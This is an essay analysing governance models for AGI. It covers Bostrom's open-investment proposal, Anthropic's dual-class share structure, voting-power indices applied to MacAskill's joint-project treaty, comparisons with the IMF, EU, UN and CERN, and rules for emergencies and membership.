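Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, observes that companies already build frontier AI and that the law already protects their owners. He proposes that the leading company, or several companies, sell shares to investors worldwide. Governments could add a treaty later if they wanted one.

The buyers would include ordinary people, pension funds, charities and government investment funds. Rivals of the United States would be welcome too, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Charities or development bodies could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest.

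In Bostrom's example, all shares pay profits, but a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone might be able to buy Class A shares, while Classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that had accepted common rules on responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to the founders. He offers these numbers only as an illustration and would ideally spread both profits and votes widely. But under this structure, spreading profits widely would not guarantee that votes were spread widely too. If founders held 1% of the shares as Class C and everyone else held Class A, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

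Foreigners will invest only if they expect to keep what they buy. The obvious threat is expropriation: the host government could seize the company or take most of its value through special taxes. Bostrom proposes that the government promise not to do this, preferably in laws and treaties. The company could also put some of its intellectual property and data centres abroad. Rich and influential Americans would also own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

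He also proposes a technical protection. A group of countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. Suppose nine countries held keys and the data centres needed messages from four of them. The data centres would shut down only if at least six countries, two-thirds of the group, withheld their messages.

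Governments would keep most of their current powers. The host government could set safety standards, vet staff, ban a product or halt development of more advanced models. Other countries could regulate what the company sold to their citizens. They could also vote their shares, put diplomatic pressure on the host and, as a last resort, seize any data centres on their territory. A dangerous project would need the consent of both the company and its government, whereas under nationalisation it would need only the government's.

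The model's main attraction is speed, because investors could start buying shares immediately. It also needs little public money and gives the companies less reason to resist than a merger would. Rivals might feel slightly less need to race if they owned part of the winner, though Bostrom accepts that this would not make them abandon their own projects today.

He also argues from fairness, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. A nationalised American project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have none.

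This comparison is a weaker argument against a joint project. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world. If all those people had equal stakes, the same formula would give 0.91, the same as Bostrom's estimate for shares. America's majority would make the real distribution less equal, but special voting shares would also make the distribution in Bostrom's model less equal.

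Bostrom recognises other advantages of a coalition. A group of governments might seem a more legitimate creator of AGI than a foreign company. They could arrange for members' profits to escape American tax. China might also be more willing to close its own projects in favour of an intergovernmental one than in favour of a company in California.

### Anthropic's shares

The model has since had a partial trial. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a company with five classes of shares, only one of which the public can buy. Four of them determine how profits and control are divided:

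| Class | Holder | Votes | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
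| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic told investors in its filing that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If one country's investors bought a fifth of the Class A shares, Bostrom's suggested limit, they would have about 10% of the votes on most questions. Even if foreigners bought every Class A share, the founders could still outvote them with their single Class F share.

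The founders can keep this power without owning much of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The Class F share would keep its 50.1% regardless, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing new stock. It disappears only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

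If most of the founders could not agree on how to vote, the Class F share would follow the split among Class A votes, and outside investors could decide the result. This rule protects the company from deadlock, but outside investors can't cause the disagreement that triggers it.

The trust is a separate check because its trustees choose most of the directors. Four of its five seats are filled, all by people from American institutions: a global health charity, a national-security think tank, the Federal Reserve and Harvard. No trustee represents foreign shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave, after which the trust would take over.

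Founder control may be good for safety. Anthropic made its stock-market debut in November, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that the company was expected to spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience as it burned billions of dollars. Shareholders who lost patience could not vote to replace the founders with people willing to release models sooner. But nobody outside can replace the founders if they become reckless themselves.

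Anthropic's example is a serious problem for Bostrom because he lists voting rights as one of the main ways other countries could influence AGI. Anthropic never promised to follow his model, and his paper allows founders to keep special shares. But the founders of a successful company have little reason to sell control when investors will buy shares without it. Anthropic is not unusual, since Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

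Foreign owners would still receive profits, which might reduce their resentment. But receiving profits would not let them find out what the company's most capable model could do or stop the company from deploying it. A government worried about an attack on its power grid needs a say in how the model behaves, which profits alone don't provide.

### If the host government takes over

The leading AI company has to be based in some country, and that country's government could seize it. This problem troubles the joint project's designers most, and each alternative to the project needs an answer to it.

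Several competing companies can watch each other, but they offer much less protection if they are all based in the same country. Most of the leading ones are American, so one government could take control of most of them at once, and it might not need to buy or nationalise them. Bostrom describes how the United States already steers its weapons makers. It is their main customer, places its own employees in their factories, can demand priority for its orders and can limit foreign owners' votes. Investors have noticed that politics can threaten an AI company too. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) titled their article on Anthropic's filing *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.

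An inspectorate might see a government take over an AI company and have no grounds to object. Red lines usually forbid dangerous systems or uses, so nationalising a company with an approved model would not cross them. A treaty could prohibit such a seizure, but campaigners would then be asking the United States to give up authority over its own companies, which is close to what a joint project would require.

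Bostrom has the most developed answer, because he considers expropriation from the start. But his answer depends on promises by the government that would benefit from breaking them, and the pressure to break them would increase as AI improved. He expects rapid progress to require an unusually close relationship between company and government, perhaps with officials inside the company or a formal partnership. By the time AGI arrived, the private company might look much like the national project he wanted to avoid.

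The cryptographic keys and foreign data centres would give other countries stronger protection than a promise, but they would require the United States to let foreign governments shut down its most important company. If the United States would accept that for Bostrom's investors, it could accept it for the members of a joint project. Otherwise, foreign shareholders would have little protection beyond American courts and the goodwill of whoever was president.

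## Can voting rules restrain the strongest member?

In a joint AI project, a member's voting power would depend less on how many votes it had than on which combinations of members could win. If one country holds 51% of the votes and a simple majority decides everything, a country with the other 49% has no say.

### Votes and voting power

A voting power index measures how often a member's vote decides the outcome. The best known is the Banzhaf index, proposed by Lionel Penrose in 1946 and again by John Banzhaf in 1965. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) uses it to estimate how new members would change the balance of voting power among EU governments.

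The calculation starts with every possible coalition, meaning any group of members that might vote yes together. A member is critical to a coalition if the coalition wins with that member's votes and loses without them. The index for member i is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

where ηᵢ is the number of coalitions to which member i is critical and n is the number of members.

Suppose that countries A, B, C and D have 52, 20, 15 and 13 votes, and that a decision needs 67. Nothing can pass without A, because the other three have only 48 votes between them. Six coalitions win: AB, AC, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A is critical to all six, meaning that each would lose without it. B is critical to AB and ABD, and C is critical to AC and ACD. D is critical to none, because every winning coalition that includes D would still win without it. The counts are 6, 2, 2 and 0, out of a total of 10, so A has 60%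 of the power, B and C have 20% each, and D has none, despite having 13% of the votes.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. The last column below gives the chance that a proposal passes if each country independently votes yes half the time.

| Votes needed | A (52) | B (20) | C (15) | D (13) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 65 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 44% |
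| 67 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 38% |
| 85 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6% |

Raising the threshold from 65 to 67 takes away all of D's power and doubles B's and C's. Higher thresholds also steadily reduce A's power, but the group agrees on less and less.

Governments have made this kind of mistake in a real treaty. From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, gave four votes each to France, West Germany and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. As *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) explains, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. It would have mattered only if the other countries' votes had added up to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

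*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) adds that this was true only when the Council voted on a proposal from the European Commission. For other weighted votes, the treaty also required the approval of four of the six countries. The three large countries together had 12 votes but still needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Luxembourg could also gain influence by cooperating with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three chose a position by majority vote and cast their five votes together, Luxembourg would have half as much power as France.

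The smaller founders in MacAskill's plan could also try to agree among themselves before each important vote. But a bloc helps only if its combined votes can change the result, and under some versions of the plan they couldn't.

Power indices have an obvious weakness because they treat countries as if they voted independently and, as Kovács and colleagues acknowledge, leave out political ties. If D always votes with A, an index that ignores this will be wrong about both. A common alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, is based on the orders in which countries could join a coalition. It gives A about 67% of the power, B and C 17% each, and D nothing. Both indices show what the rules allow, so they are most useful for finding members like D, whose votes can't affect the outcome whatever their politics.

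### What 52% of the equity can do

Under MacAskill's plan, the United States' 52% share would give it a Banzhaf index of 100% on ordinary matters and every other member an index of zero.

The two-thirds rule for major decisions may not force the United States to find partners, because equity that companies and individuals hold carries no votes. The United States would hold 52% of all equity, which is enough for a two-thirds majority if 78% or less of the equity carries votes. If companies bought the whole 23% that the plan sets aside for later investors, only 77% would carry votes. The United States would then have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone.

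MacAskill does not discuss this possibility. It follows from his figures if the two-thirds threshold applies only to equity that carries votes, which the draft treaty doesn't make clear. The calculation also assumes that the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. It may not, because Forethought's text lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and doesn't mention it for non-members. Without those votes, the American share would be even larger:

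| Who holds the 23% for later investors | US votes if the 10% reserve carries votes | US votes if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Companies only, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Half companies, half governments | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Governments only | 52.0% | 57.8% |

Presumably nobody can vote unsold equity, so the United States would start with more than two-thirds of the votes. To bring its share below two-thirds, other governments would have to buy more than one percentage point of the equity if the reserve carries votes, and more than 11 points if it doesn't.

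Voting rules might never restrain the United States. Treaty amendments are among the major decisions, so the United States could use its initial two-thirds of the vote to abolish the two-thirds rule. It might also be able to postpone sales to governments, since the timing of sales isn't on the list of major decisions.

Requiring the consent of six of the nine founders, the condition missing from the draft treaty, would prevent all this, because any four founders other than the United States could stop a major decision. If the United States has two-thirds of the votes, this condition cuts its Banzhaf index on major decisions from 100% to about 25%. Each of the other eight founders gets about 9%, so New Zealand's consent would count for as much as Japan's.

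This does restrain the United States, though fairly loosely. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand supported it as their main intelligence partner, it would need the support of only one of the four chip-supplying founders. It could therefore win even if Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands all objected.

Another fix is to change what the threshold counts. Vermeule's *Absolute Majority Rules* (2007) compares rules that count only the people who vote with rules that require a majority of everyone entitled to vote. He argues that the stricter rules can protect a majority from strategic behaviour by a minority. MacAskill's treaty could go further and require two-thirds of all equity, including unsold equity and non-voting shares. The United States would then always need almost 15 percentage points beyond its own share.

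This would reverse the effect of selling shares to companies. If companies held the whole 23%, the United States and all the countries in good standing would have 62% between them, so the eight other founders could block a major decision by voting together. If their shares were equal, any six of them could do so. Depending on how two-thirds is defined, the same sale would give either the United States sole control or its allies a joint veto, so the treaty itself should settle the definition.

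Neither repair would let the allies make a major decision against American wishes. With 52% of the equity, the United States could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority, including one to enforce the treaty against itself.

### What other organisations do

The strongest member is much weaker in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Votes depend mainly on quotas, the amounts countries contribute, which broadly reflect the size of their economies. The United States held about 16.5% of the votes in 2024, according to the IMF's voting table. Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, any change in quotas needs 85% of the voting power, so the United States can block it alone. The same threshold applies to expelling a member and to issuing special drawing rights, the IMF's reserve asset, according to the IMF's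 list of special majorities.

The original agreement, which the U.S. Government published in its collection of statutes, required only four-fifths of the votes to change quotas. If that threshold still applied, the United States, with 16.5% of the votes, could not block a change on its own today. A veto of this kind depends on small margins. The World Bank's *United States* page lists the country as having 16.05% of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm in April 2026, barely more than the 15% needed to block amendments there.

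*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports the economist Dennis Leech's finding that the 85% rule severely limits the IMF's ability to act, and that American voting power falls steeply as the required majority rises. The four-country example shows the same pattern. A very high threshold guarantees the United States a veto but makes it harder to pass its own proposals. MacAskill's draft treaty would give the United States a veto without that drawback.

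An AI project could copy two other IMF rules. Under the IMF's original agreement, no country's quota could change without that country's consent. In an AI project, this rule would protect a small founder from members who voted to shrink its share. IMF members can also suspend a country's voting rights with 70% of the votes. The members other than the United States together hold over 80%, so they could in principle suspend U.S. voting rights. The allies in MacAskill's plan could never do so under the same rule. One solution is to exclude an accused member's votes when the others decide whether it has broken the rules.

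To amend the IMF's agreement, supporters need three-fifths of the members as well as 85% of the votes. Such double majorities stop a few large members from outvoting many small ones, and many small ones from outvoting the members that pay. G-24 (2023), a group of developing countries, would require a majority of countries alongside the majority of weighted votes for more IMF decisions. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) traces double majorities to a Jewish community in seventeenth-century Moravia and compares them to a parliament with two houses. MacAskill's condition about founders works in the same way.

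The EU's double majority comes closer to restraining a dominant member. Most laws need the support of at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Kovács and colleagues explain that a blocking minority must also include at least four countries. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, more than the 35% needed to block a law, but they can't block one without a fourth country.

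The EU's rule, applied to MacAskill's nine founders, would require five countries with 65% of the population to pass a major decision. The United States has about 45% of the founders' combined 760 million people, so the population test alone would give it a veto. But the rule also requires at least four countries to block a decision, so the United States would need three allies.

The United States is unlikely to accept being outvoted. EU governments don't fully accept it either, since they still require unanimity for most decisions on foreign policy, defence and tax. An AI project for collective defence would involve the kind of decisions on which they have kept their vetoes.

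The United Nations Security Council protects several strong members at once. A non-procedural decision needs nine of the 15 votes and fails if China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States votes against it. If an abstention counts as a no, each of these permanent members has a Banzhaf index of about 16.7%. The ten elected members have about 1.65% each, which gives them slightly less power together than one permanent member.

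*Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010) recounts how the Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo defended the veto in 1945 by pointing out that equal votes would give each Icelander as much voting power as 1,120 Americans. Lockwood Payton finds the argument shaky because a rule based on population would have given India more votes than Britain or France.

| Organisation | Important decisions need | Can the strongest member decide alone? | Can it block alone? |
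|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | Yes, if 78% of equity or less carries votes | Yes |
| MacAskill's summary | The same, plus six of nine founders | No | Yes |
| IMF | 85% of the total voting power | No | Yes |
| Council of the EU, for most laws | 55% of countries with 65% of the population | No | No |
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 members and no permanent member against | No | Yes |

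A veto is safest where deadlock means nothing happens, as in MIRI's proposed treaty. The allies could therefore accept an American veto over deployment much more easily than one over enforcement.

### Why every rule disappoints somebody

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, reviewed the main voting systems and judged all of them unsatisfactory. They attributed this less to the selfishness of great powers than to the difficulty of designing a rule that lets a group decide efficiently and also protects each member's legitimate interests.

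According to passages quoted by Forethought, a decision under unanimity has to leave every member at least as well off as before, or somebody will veto it. But a member that would benefit can still refuse to agree until the others pay it. Majority rule solves this problem because the majority can outvote the holdout. However, it also lets the majority pass decisions that do more harm than good overall, as long as the harm falls on the minority. Requiring a supermajority reduces this exploitation but makes agreement harder to reach.

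In an AI project, the Netherlands might hold out by refusing to approve a safe model until its companies get cheaper access. A majority might exploit the other members by deploying a model that makes itself richer and leaves them open to cyberattack. A high voting threshold is worth many delays if a bad deployment could be catastrophic, but it would needlessly slow routine decisions such as buying electricity.

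The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, uses different voting rules for different decisions. Its members are especially cautious about dividing the profits, which requires consensus in the council. The United States did not join, even though a 1994 agreement would have placed it in a group of four similar countries and let it block a decision with the support of two others. Posner and Sykes suggest that it could hold out for better terms because deep-sea mining wasn't yet profitable. With AI, the United States could hold out because its companies are ahead, so even a generous share of the votes might not persuade it to join.

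Posner and Sykes think quadratic voting could in theory solve the problem. Voters buy votes, and the total price is the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs one unit, two cost four, and ten cost 100. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) present the method as an answer to a basic flaw in ordinary majority rule, which lets a small majority with little at stake outvote a minority with a great deal at stake. Under quadratic voting, the minority can buy more votes on the questions that matter most to it.

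The squared price would also make it expensive for one member to outvote the rest. If each of the eight smaller founders spent one unit, they would have eight votes between them. The United States would have to spend 64 units to match them, compared with eight at a fixed price.

Fixed prices already favour rich countries. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) estimates that voting power in the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times as much as high-income countries, relative to the size of their economies, and that high-income countries hold 70% of the votes. Selling the remaining equity in MacAskill's proposal would probably favour rich countries too.

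Quadratic voting has problems in a group this small. The theory behind it works best with many voters who each have little influence. Friendly countries could also save money by splitting their purchases. Ten votes cost one country 100 units, but two countries that buy five each pay 50 in total. And a country that expected AGI to make it enormously rich could spend almost anything on the one vote that gave it control.

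Designers could replace money with credits and give each member the same number, but the United States would be very unlikely to accept the same budget as New Zealand. Posner and Sykes themselves thought the method might be too new or unusual for governments to adopt soon. A joint AI project could still try it on lower-stakes questions, such as how to divide computing time among research programmes. Members would have many chances to trade one preference against another, and a strange result would do little damage.

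### When a member ignores the vote

A voting rule works only if the losers accept the result. In a country, courts and police can make them do so. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, studied voting without such enforcement. In their model, a sovereign government follows a collective decision only if it is better off doing so. Unanimity is the best system under a wide range of conditions, since a government has little reason to disobey a decision it could have vetoed.

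Majority rule can also survive in the model, especially among members with similar preferences that make many decisions together. A country that loses one vote expects to win others, so it has a reason to keep the organisation going. An alliance of democracies that shares a laboratory might meet both conditions for years. But majority rule is at risk when one vote matters more than all the later ones. If the United States lost a vote on who would control a finished AGI, winning the next year's vote on research budgets would do little to make up for it.

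The European Economic Community's voting rules did little to restrain a determined large member. In 1965, France boycotted every meeting of the Council. The other members could have carried on without it, but keeping France involved mattered more to them than enforcing the rule. In 1966, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, brokered a compromise under which members would keep negotiating any decision that threatened a country's vital national interests until everyone could accept it. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* notes that this gave each country an informal veto that was not in the treaty.

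Many organisations avoid the problem by rarely voting. At the IMF, the chair is supposed to work out the "sense of the meeting", and around three-quarters of the UN General Assembly's resolutions pass without a vote. Lockwood Payton argues that the formal rules still matter, because governments bargain "in the shadow of the vote". They know who would win a vote if talks failed, and they make concessions accordingly. In MacAskill's project, the allies would negotiate knowing that the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. The allies might still often get their way, but only on questions the United States did not care much about.

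A formal veto may also be weaker than it looks. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) observes that members are not equally able to maintain a veto. New Zealand could legally be the fourth founder to oppose an American proposal, but it might give in if Washington threatened to cut its access to the models. A secret ballot would make such pressure harder to apply, but it would also prevent citizens from learning how their government voted.

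### Deciding within hours

Collective defence is a reason to have a joint project, but the rules that best protect members are the slowest. In March 2011, Turkey used NATO's consensus rule to hold up planning for an operation in Libya. Allies can usually spend a few days arguing before a military campaign, but that may be too long if an AI system is spreading through their power grids.

Suppose that each of nine governments has a 90% chance of approving a sound defensive measure within an hour, and that a late answer counts as a no. If their answers are independent, all nine will approve in time only about 39% of the time. If the rule requires approval from only six founders, including the United States, the measure will pass about 90% of the time. Most of the remaining failures would occur because the United States did not approve in time. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate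 how much faster the members could act if they gave up unanimity. Someone would still have to contact all nine governments and explain the evidence to them.

A project that had to react in minutes would need to delegate the decision. The members could agree in advance that a small duty team may take certain actions without asking first. The team's power would expire after a fixed time unless the members renewed it.

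The IMF has a precedent, although for a much slower kind of emergency. Under Article XXVII of its agreement, the executive board can suspend some of the IMF's financial rules for up to a year with 85% of the total voting power. Only the board of governors, where every member country has its own representative, can extend the suspension, for up to two more years and again with 85%. Ending it is easier, because the executive board can do so at any time by a simple majority.

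An AI project could keep the easy exit and the separate body for renewals, but an 85% vote at the start of an emergency would take too long. The project might instead let the duty team act for 24 hours, then require six of the nine founders to extend its powers, with a new vote every few days. Four founders could end the emergency by refusing to extend it. There should be no exception for the United States, because an exception would let it prolong an emergency that put its own officials in charge.

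The time limit matters less than the list of permitted actions, because a frontier model can do a lot in 24 hours. Disconnecting an infected data centre or repairing the members' own software seems reasonable, since the members could reverse most of it the next day. The duty team shouldn't be able to attack computers in another country, which could start a war. It also shouldn't be able to release the model weights, change the model spec or alter anyone's voting rights, because an emergency is unlikely to require any of these within a day.

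Somebody also has to decide whether an emergency exists. If the evidence comes only from the project's own staff or model, whoever controls that evidence can invent a threat. The members could require confirmation from security agencies in two countries, though this would cause some delay. They could also limit how often the team may declare an emergency, since it could otherwise declare one 24-hour emergency after another indefinitely.

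An expiry date works only if the holder of the power is willing or forced to give it up. The Roman Republic normally limited its dictators to six months, but Julius Caesar had an army behind him and became dictator for life. An IMF official who ignored the end of a suspension would have no army, but a director with a running frontier model might have something more powerful than an army. The team's access to the model would therefore have to end automatically when its legal authority expired.

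## Who may join, and who decides?

A voting rule protects only the countries that have votes. The founders of a joint AI project would choose those countries, and so decide which capable rivals stayed outside.

A small group of similar countries can agree quickly and has fewer people to vet. A wide group is more legitimate, which for Belfield means that most people accept it as fair and that it spreads the benefits of AI broadly. Legitimacy also has practical value, because a government with a stake in the project has less reason to sabotage it or build a competitor.

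Small groups also leak secrets. Belfield links American worries about admitting allies to the case of Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied on the Manhattan Project. But several of the other atomic spies were Americans, so keeping the British out would not have kept the secret. Secrecy can also make mistakes harder to correct. Belfield partly blames it for the "missile gap", a Cold War panic in the United States about a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Nine close allies could make a similar mistake about a Chinese AI project if they all relied on the same intelligence.

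Intelsat started with a small membership and expanded it later. Its permanent agreements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and many developing countries joined. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but Forethought notes that it remained tiny by comparison. An AI coalition could expand in the same way, but it could not count on its main rival staying small, since China already has the most AI computing capacity after the United States.

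### Nine founders, without Taiwan or China

MacAskill picked nine founding countries that share intelligence through the Five Eyes or help make AI chips. In Forethought's account of the plan, he calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI.

These criteria produce some odd results. New Zealand is a founder because of its intelligence ties, while France and India are not, although both could contribute far more people and money. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so by the supply-chain test it should be first on the list.

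MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still apply as an ordinary member, under the name Chinese Taipei. But only founders would hold the kill switches and the pieces of the encrypted model weights, so Taiwan would supply the project's most important component but have no physical control over the result. Belfield includes Taiwan among the partners because of its chip industry.

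Excluding Taiwan would be a real concession to Beijing, but it might achieve little. MacAskill also leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept China as a member. Taiwan would therefore give up its place for the chance of China later accepting a lesser role. China also regards Taiwan as its own territory, so members could disagree about whether using the project's AI to defend the island would honor or break the treaty's promise to respect other countries' sovereignty.

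### Should China be there from the start?

One reason to include China is that the members would otherwise still be racing it. Belfield thinks a rival that expects to lose the race has three options: accept American dominance, seek an agreement, or threaten the leader. The threats could begin with sanctions and espionage and escalate to cyberattacks, blockades or strikes. Including China in the first negotiations would make seeking an agreement more attractive to it.

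An invitation to join later is worth less to China, because it would have to accept a treaty that its rivals had written. Even if it bought all the equity set aside for later investors, it would lack the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. If it stayed outside in good standing, its companies would need the project's permission for their largest training runs, and it would get only about 1% of the equity. China would probably accept such terms only if it believed it was about to lose.

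Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", partly because a frontier model would be extremely valuable for spies to steal. As a founder, China would also hold part of the model's encrypted weights and be able to shut down data centres. Those powers would be China's best protection against American misuse of the project, but the other founders would be giving them to a government whose hackers they were trying to keep out. MacAskill also wants democracies in charge because he expects them to be more open to moral reflection and compromise.

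These objections apply to sharing the laboratory, but they are much weaker against including China in the ban on outside training and the inspections that enforce it. The IAEA (2025) lists the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan among the 35 members of its board for 2025–2026. These five countries can oversee nuclear inspections together because none of them has to show the others how to build a bomb. An AI treaty could likewise give China an equal part in setting and checking compute thresholds while a smaller group kept the weights.

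China might still refuse to limit its own companies while an American-led project continued to train larger models. It would have more reason to accept a threshold that also bound the project, at least for an agreed period. The founders would then have to give up some of the lead the project was supposed to provide.

### What the other countries would get

CERN has long had different levels of participation. According to CERN, associate members pay less than full members and can attend all but the closed sessions of its Council, but they have no vote. Observers can attend only the open sessions. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members and 11 associates. India and Pakistan are both associates, so a country can gain a place at CERN without its rival losing one.

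MacAskill's plan also has three levels: founders, later members who buy equity, and non-members in good standing. The treaty would promise the last group a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" on top of its equity and access to the models. But only members could buy frontier chips, which in the draft treaty start with the H100. A non-member in good standing would therefore depend on model access that the project could switch off. It could avoid this by investing and becoming a member, though the draft doesn't say how much it would have to invest.

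The 10% reserve, with half of it split equally and half by population, would give most of these countries very little. The figures below assume that all 184 UN members other than the nine founders qualify, and that the founders take nothing from the reserve. The 184 countries have about 7.4 billion people in total. The last column also assumes that the project makes a profit of $1 trillion in one year.

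| Country | Population | Share of equity | Profit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 0.4 million | 0.027% | $690 |
| Austria | 9 million | 0.033% | $36 |
| Kenya | 57 million | 0.07% | $11 |
| Brazil | 213 million | 0.17% | $8 |
| China | 1.41 billion | 0.97% | $7 |
| India | 1.46 billion | 1.01% | $7 |

Austria's 0.03% is typical, since about half the world's countries have fewer people. The half of the reserve that is split equally among countries matters most to tiny countries, and gives each Icelander about 100 times as much as each Indian. Each American's share of the same profit would be about $1,500, but the United States would have paid for its equity, unlike the countries in the table.

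None of these shares would bring a seat on the project's board, because seats would go to countries that had provided more than 1% of the investment, and the reserved equity is a gift. If the rule counted equity instead, India would barely qualify. Its share would drop to about 0.92% if the founders also drew on the reserve, which the draft treaty seems to allow.

The 1% rule could exclude founders as well. MacAskill doesn't say how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15%. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2% and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, just under 1%, so neither would have a seat. It would be safer to guarantee every founder a seat and to let groups of other countries elect a few shared representatives. India and Brazil could also attend without a vote, as they can at most CERN Council meetings, so that they hear what the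 project is planning.

### How insiders can misuse membership rules

When countries share seats, somebody has to decide which countries belong to each group. The IAEA's board handles the agency's budget and the choice of its director general. The agency assigns 22 of the board's 35 seats through eight regional groups, and a country can join a group only if the existing members agree. In *Regional Groupings and the Distribution of Political Power in International Organizations*, Edwards (2026) describes how Kazakhstan could not stand for the board because no group would admit it, even though it is the world's largest uranium producer and had given up the nuclear weapons on its territory.

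Edwards explains that Kazakhstan's importance counted against it, since any group that admitted it would gain a strong competitor for the group's seats. In 2024, for example, South Korea supported Kazakhstan's entry into the Far East group on condition that this did not affect South Korea's own status on the board, according to a document on the IAEA's website. The group admitted Kazakhstan in November 2025. Negotiations had begun in 2009, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA* (2025).

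The Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts* counted twelve countries that still had no regional group in the IAEA. A 1999 amendment would place every member in one, but two-thirds of the membership must approve it. As of 2023, only 64 of 174 members had done so, according to the Arms Control Association. An AI project should assign every member to a group in its founding treaty, before any member holds a seat it might want to protect.

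The IAEA kept a full member away from power without ever voting to exclude it. In an AI project, insiders could use the membership rules in other ways:

- They could admit friends. Under MacAskill's two-thirds rule, the United States could block the refusal of any willing applicant, so it could bring in a friendly government and even lend it the money to buy equity.
- They could refuse rivals. Under a unanimity rule like CERN's, one government with a grudge can keep a qualified country out.
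- They could declare a country out of good standing. It would lose its income from the project and its AI-related trade, and its citizens might lose services they had come to depend on.

MacAskill's default in favour of admission is a sensible protection against the second kind of abuse. His fixed list of founders limits the first kind, because a newcomer can add votes to one side but doesn't count towards the six of the nine founders who must agree.

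The rules on good standing need more work. The draft treaty doesn't define the "aggressive action" that would cost a country its standing, and a majority could stretch the phrase to cover a trade dispute. It also has no rule for when neither side has the two-thirds of the votes needed to settle a country's standing. The United States can protect any friend that breaks the rules if countries start out in good standing, or keep out any country it dislikes if they have to win that standing by a vote.

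The reserve also gives countries a reason to accuse each other. If China lost its standing and the remaining countries divided its share, India's share would rise from 1.01% to about 1.24%. The project could remove this incentive by holding a suspended country's share in a separate account until that country returned.

### CERN and Russia

CERN's break with Russia shows how slowly an organisation may cut ties, even when many of its members consider the case clear. Russia was an observer at CERN, and Russian institutes worked there under a cooperation agreement. CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the cooperation lasted until 30 November 2024.

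The Council could let Russia's agreement expire without proving that Russia had broken a rule. Such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice, as CERN (2023) explained when it announced the decision. Removing a full member would have been harder. CERN's treaty allows this only if the country has failed to fulfil its obligations and two-thirds of all the members agree. The treaty does not oblige members to refrain from invading a neighbour, so lawyers could have argued for years about whether the war counted as such a failure.

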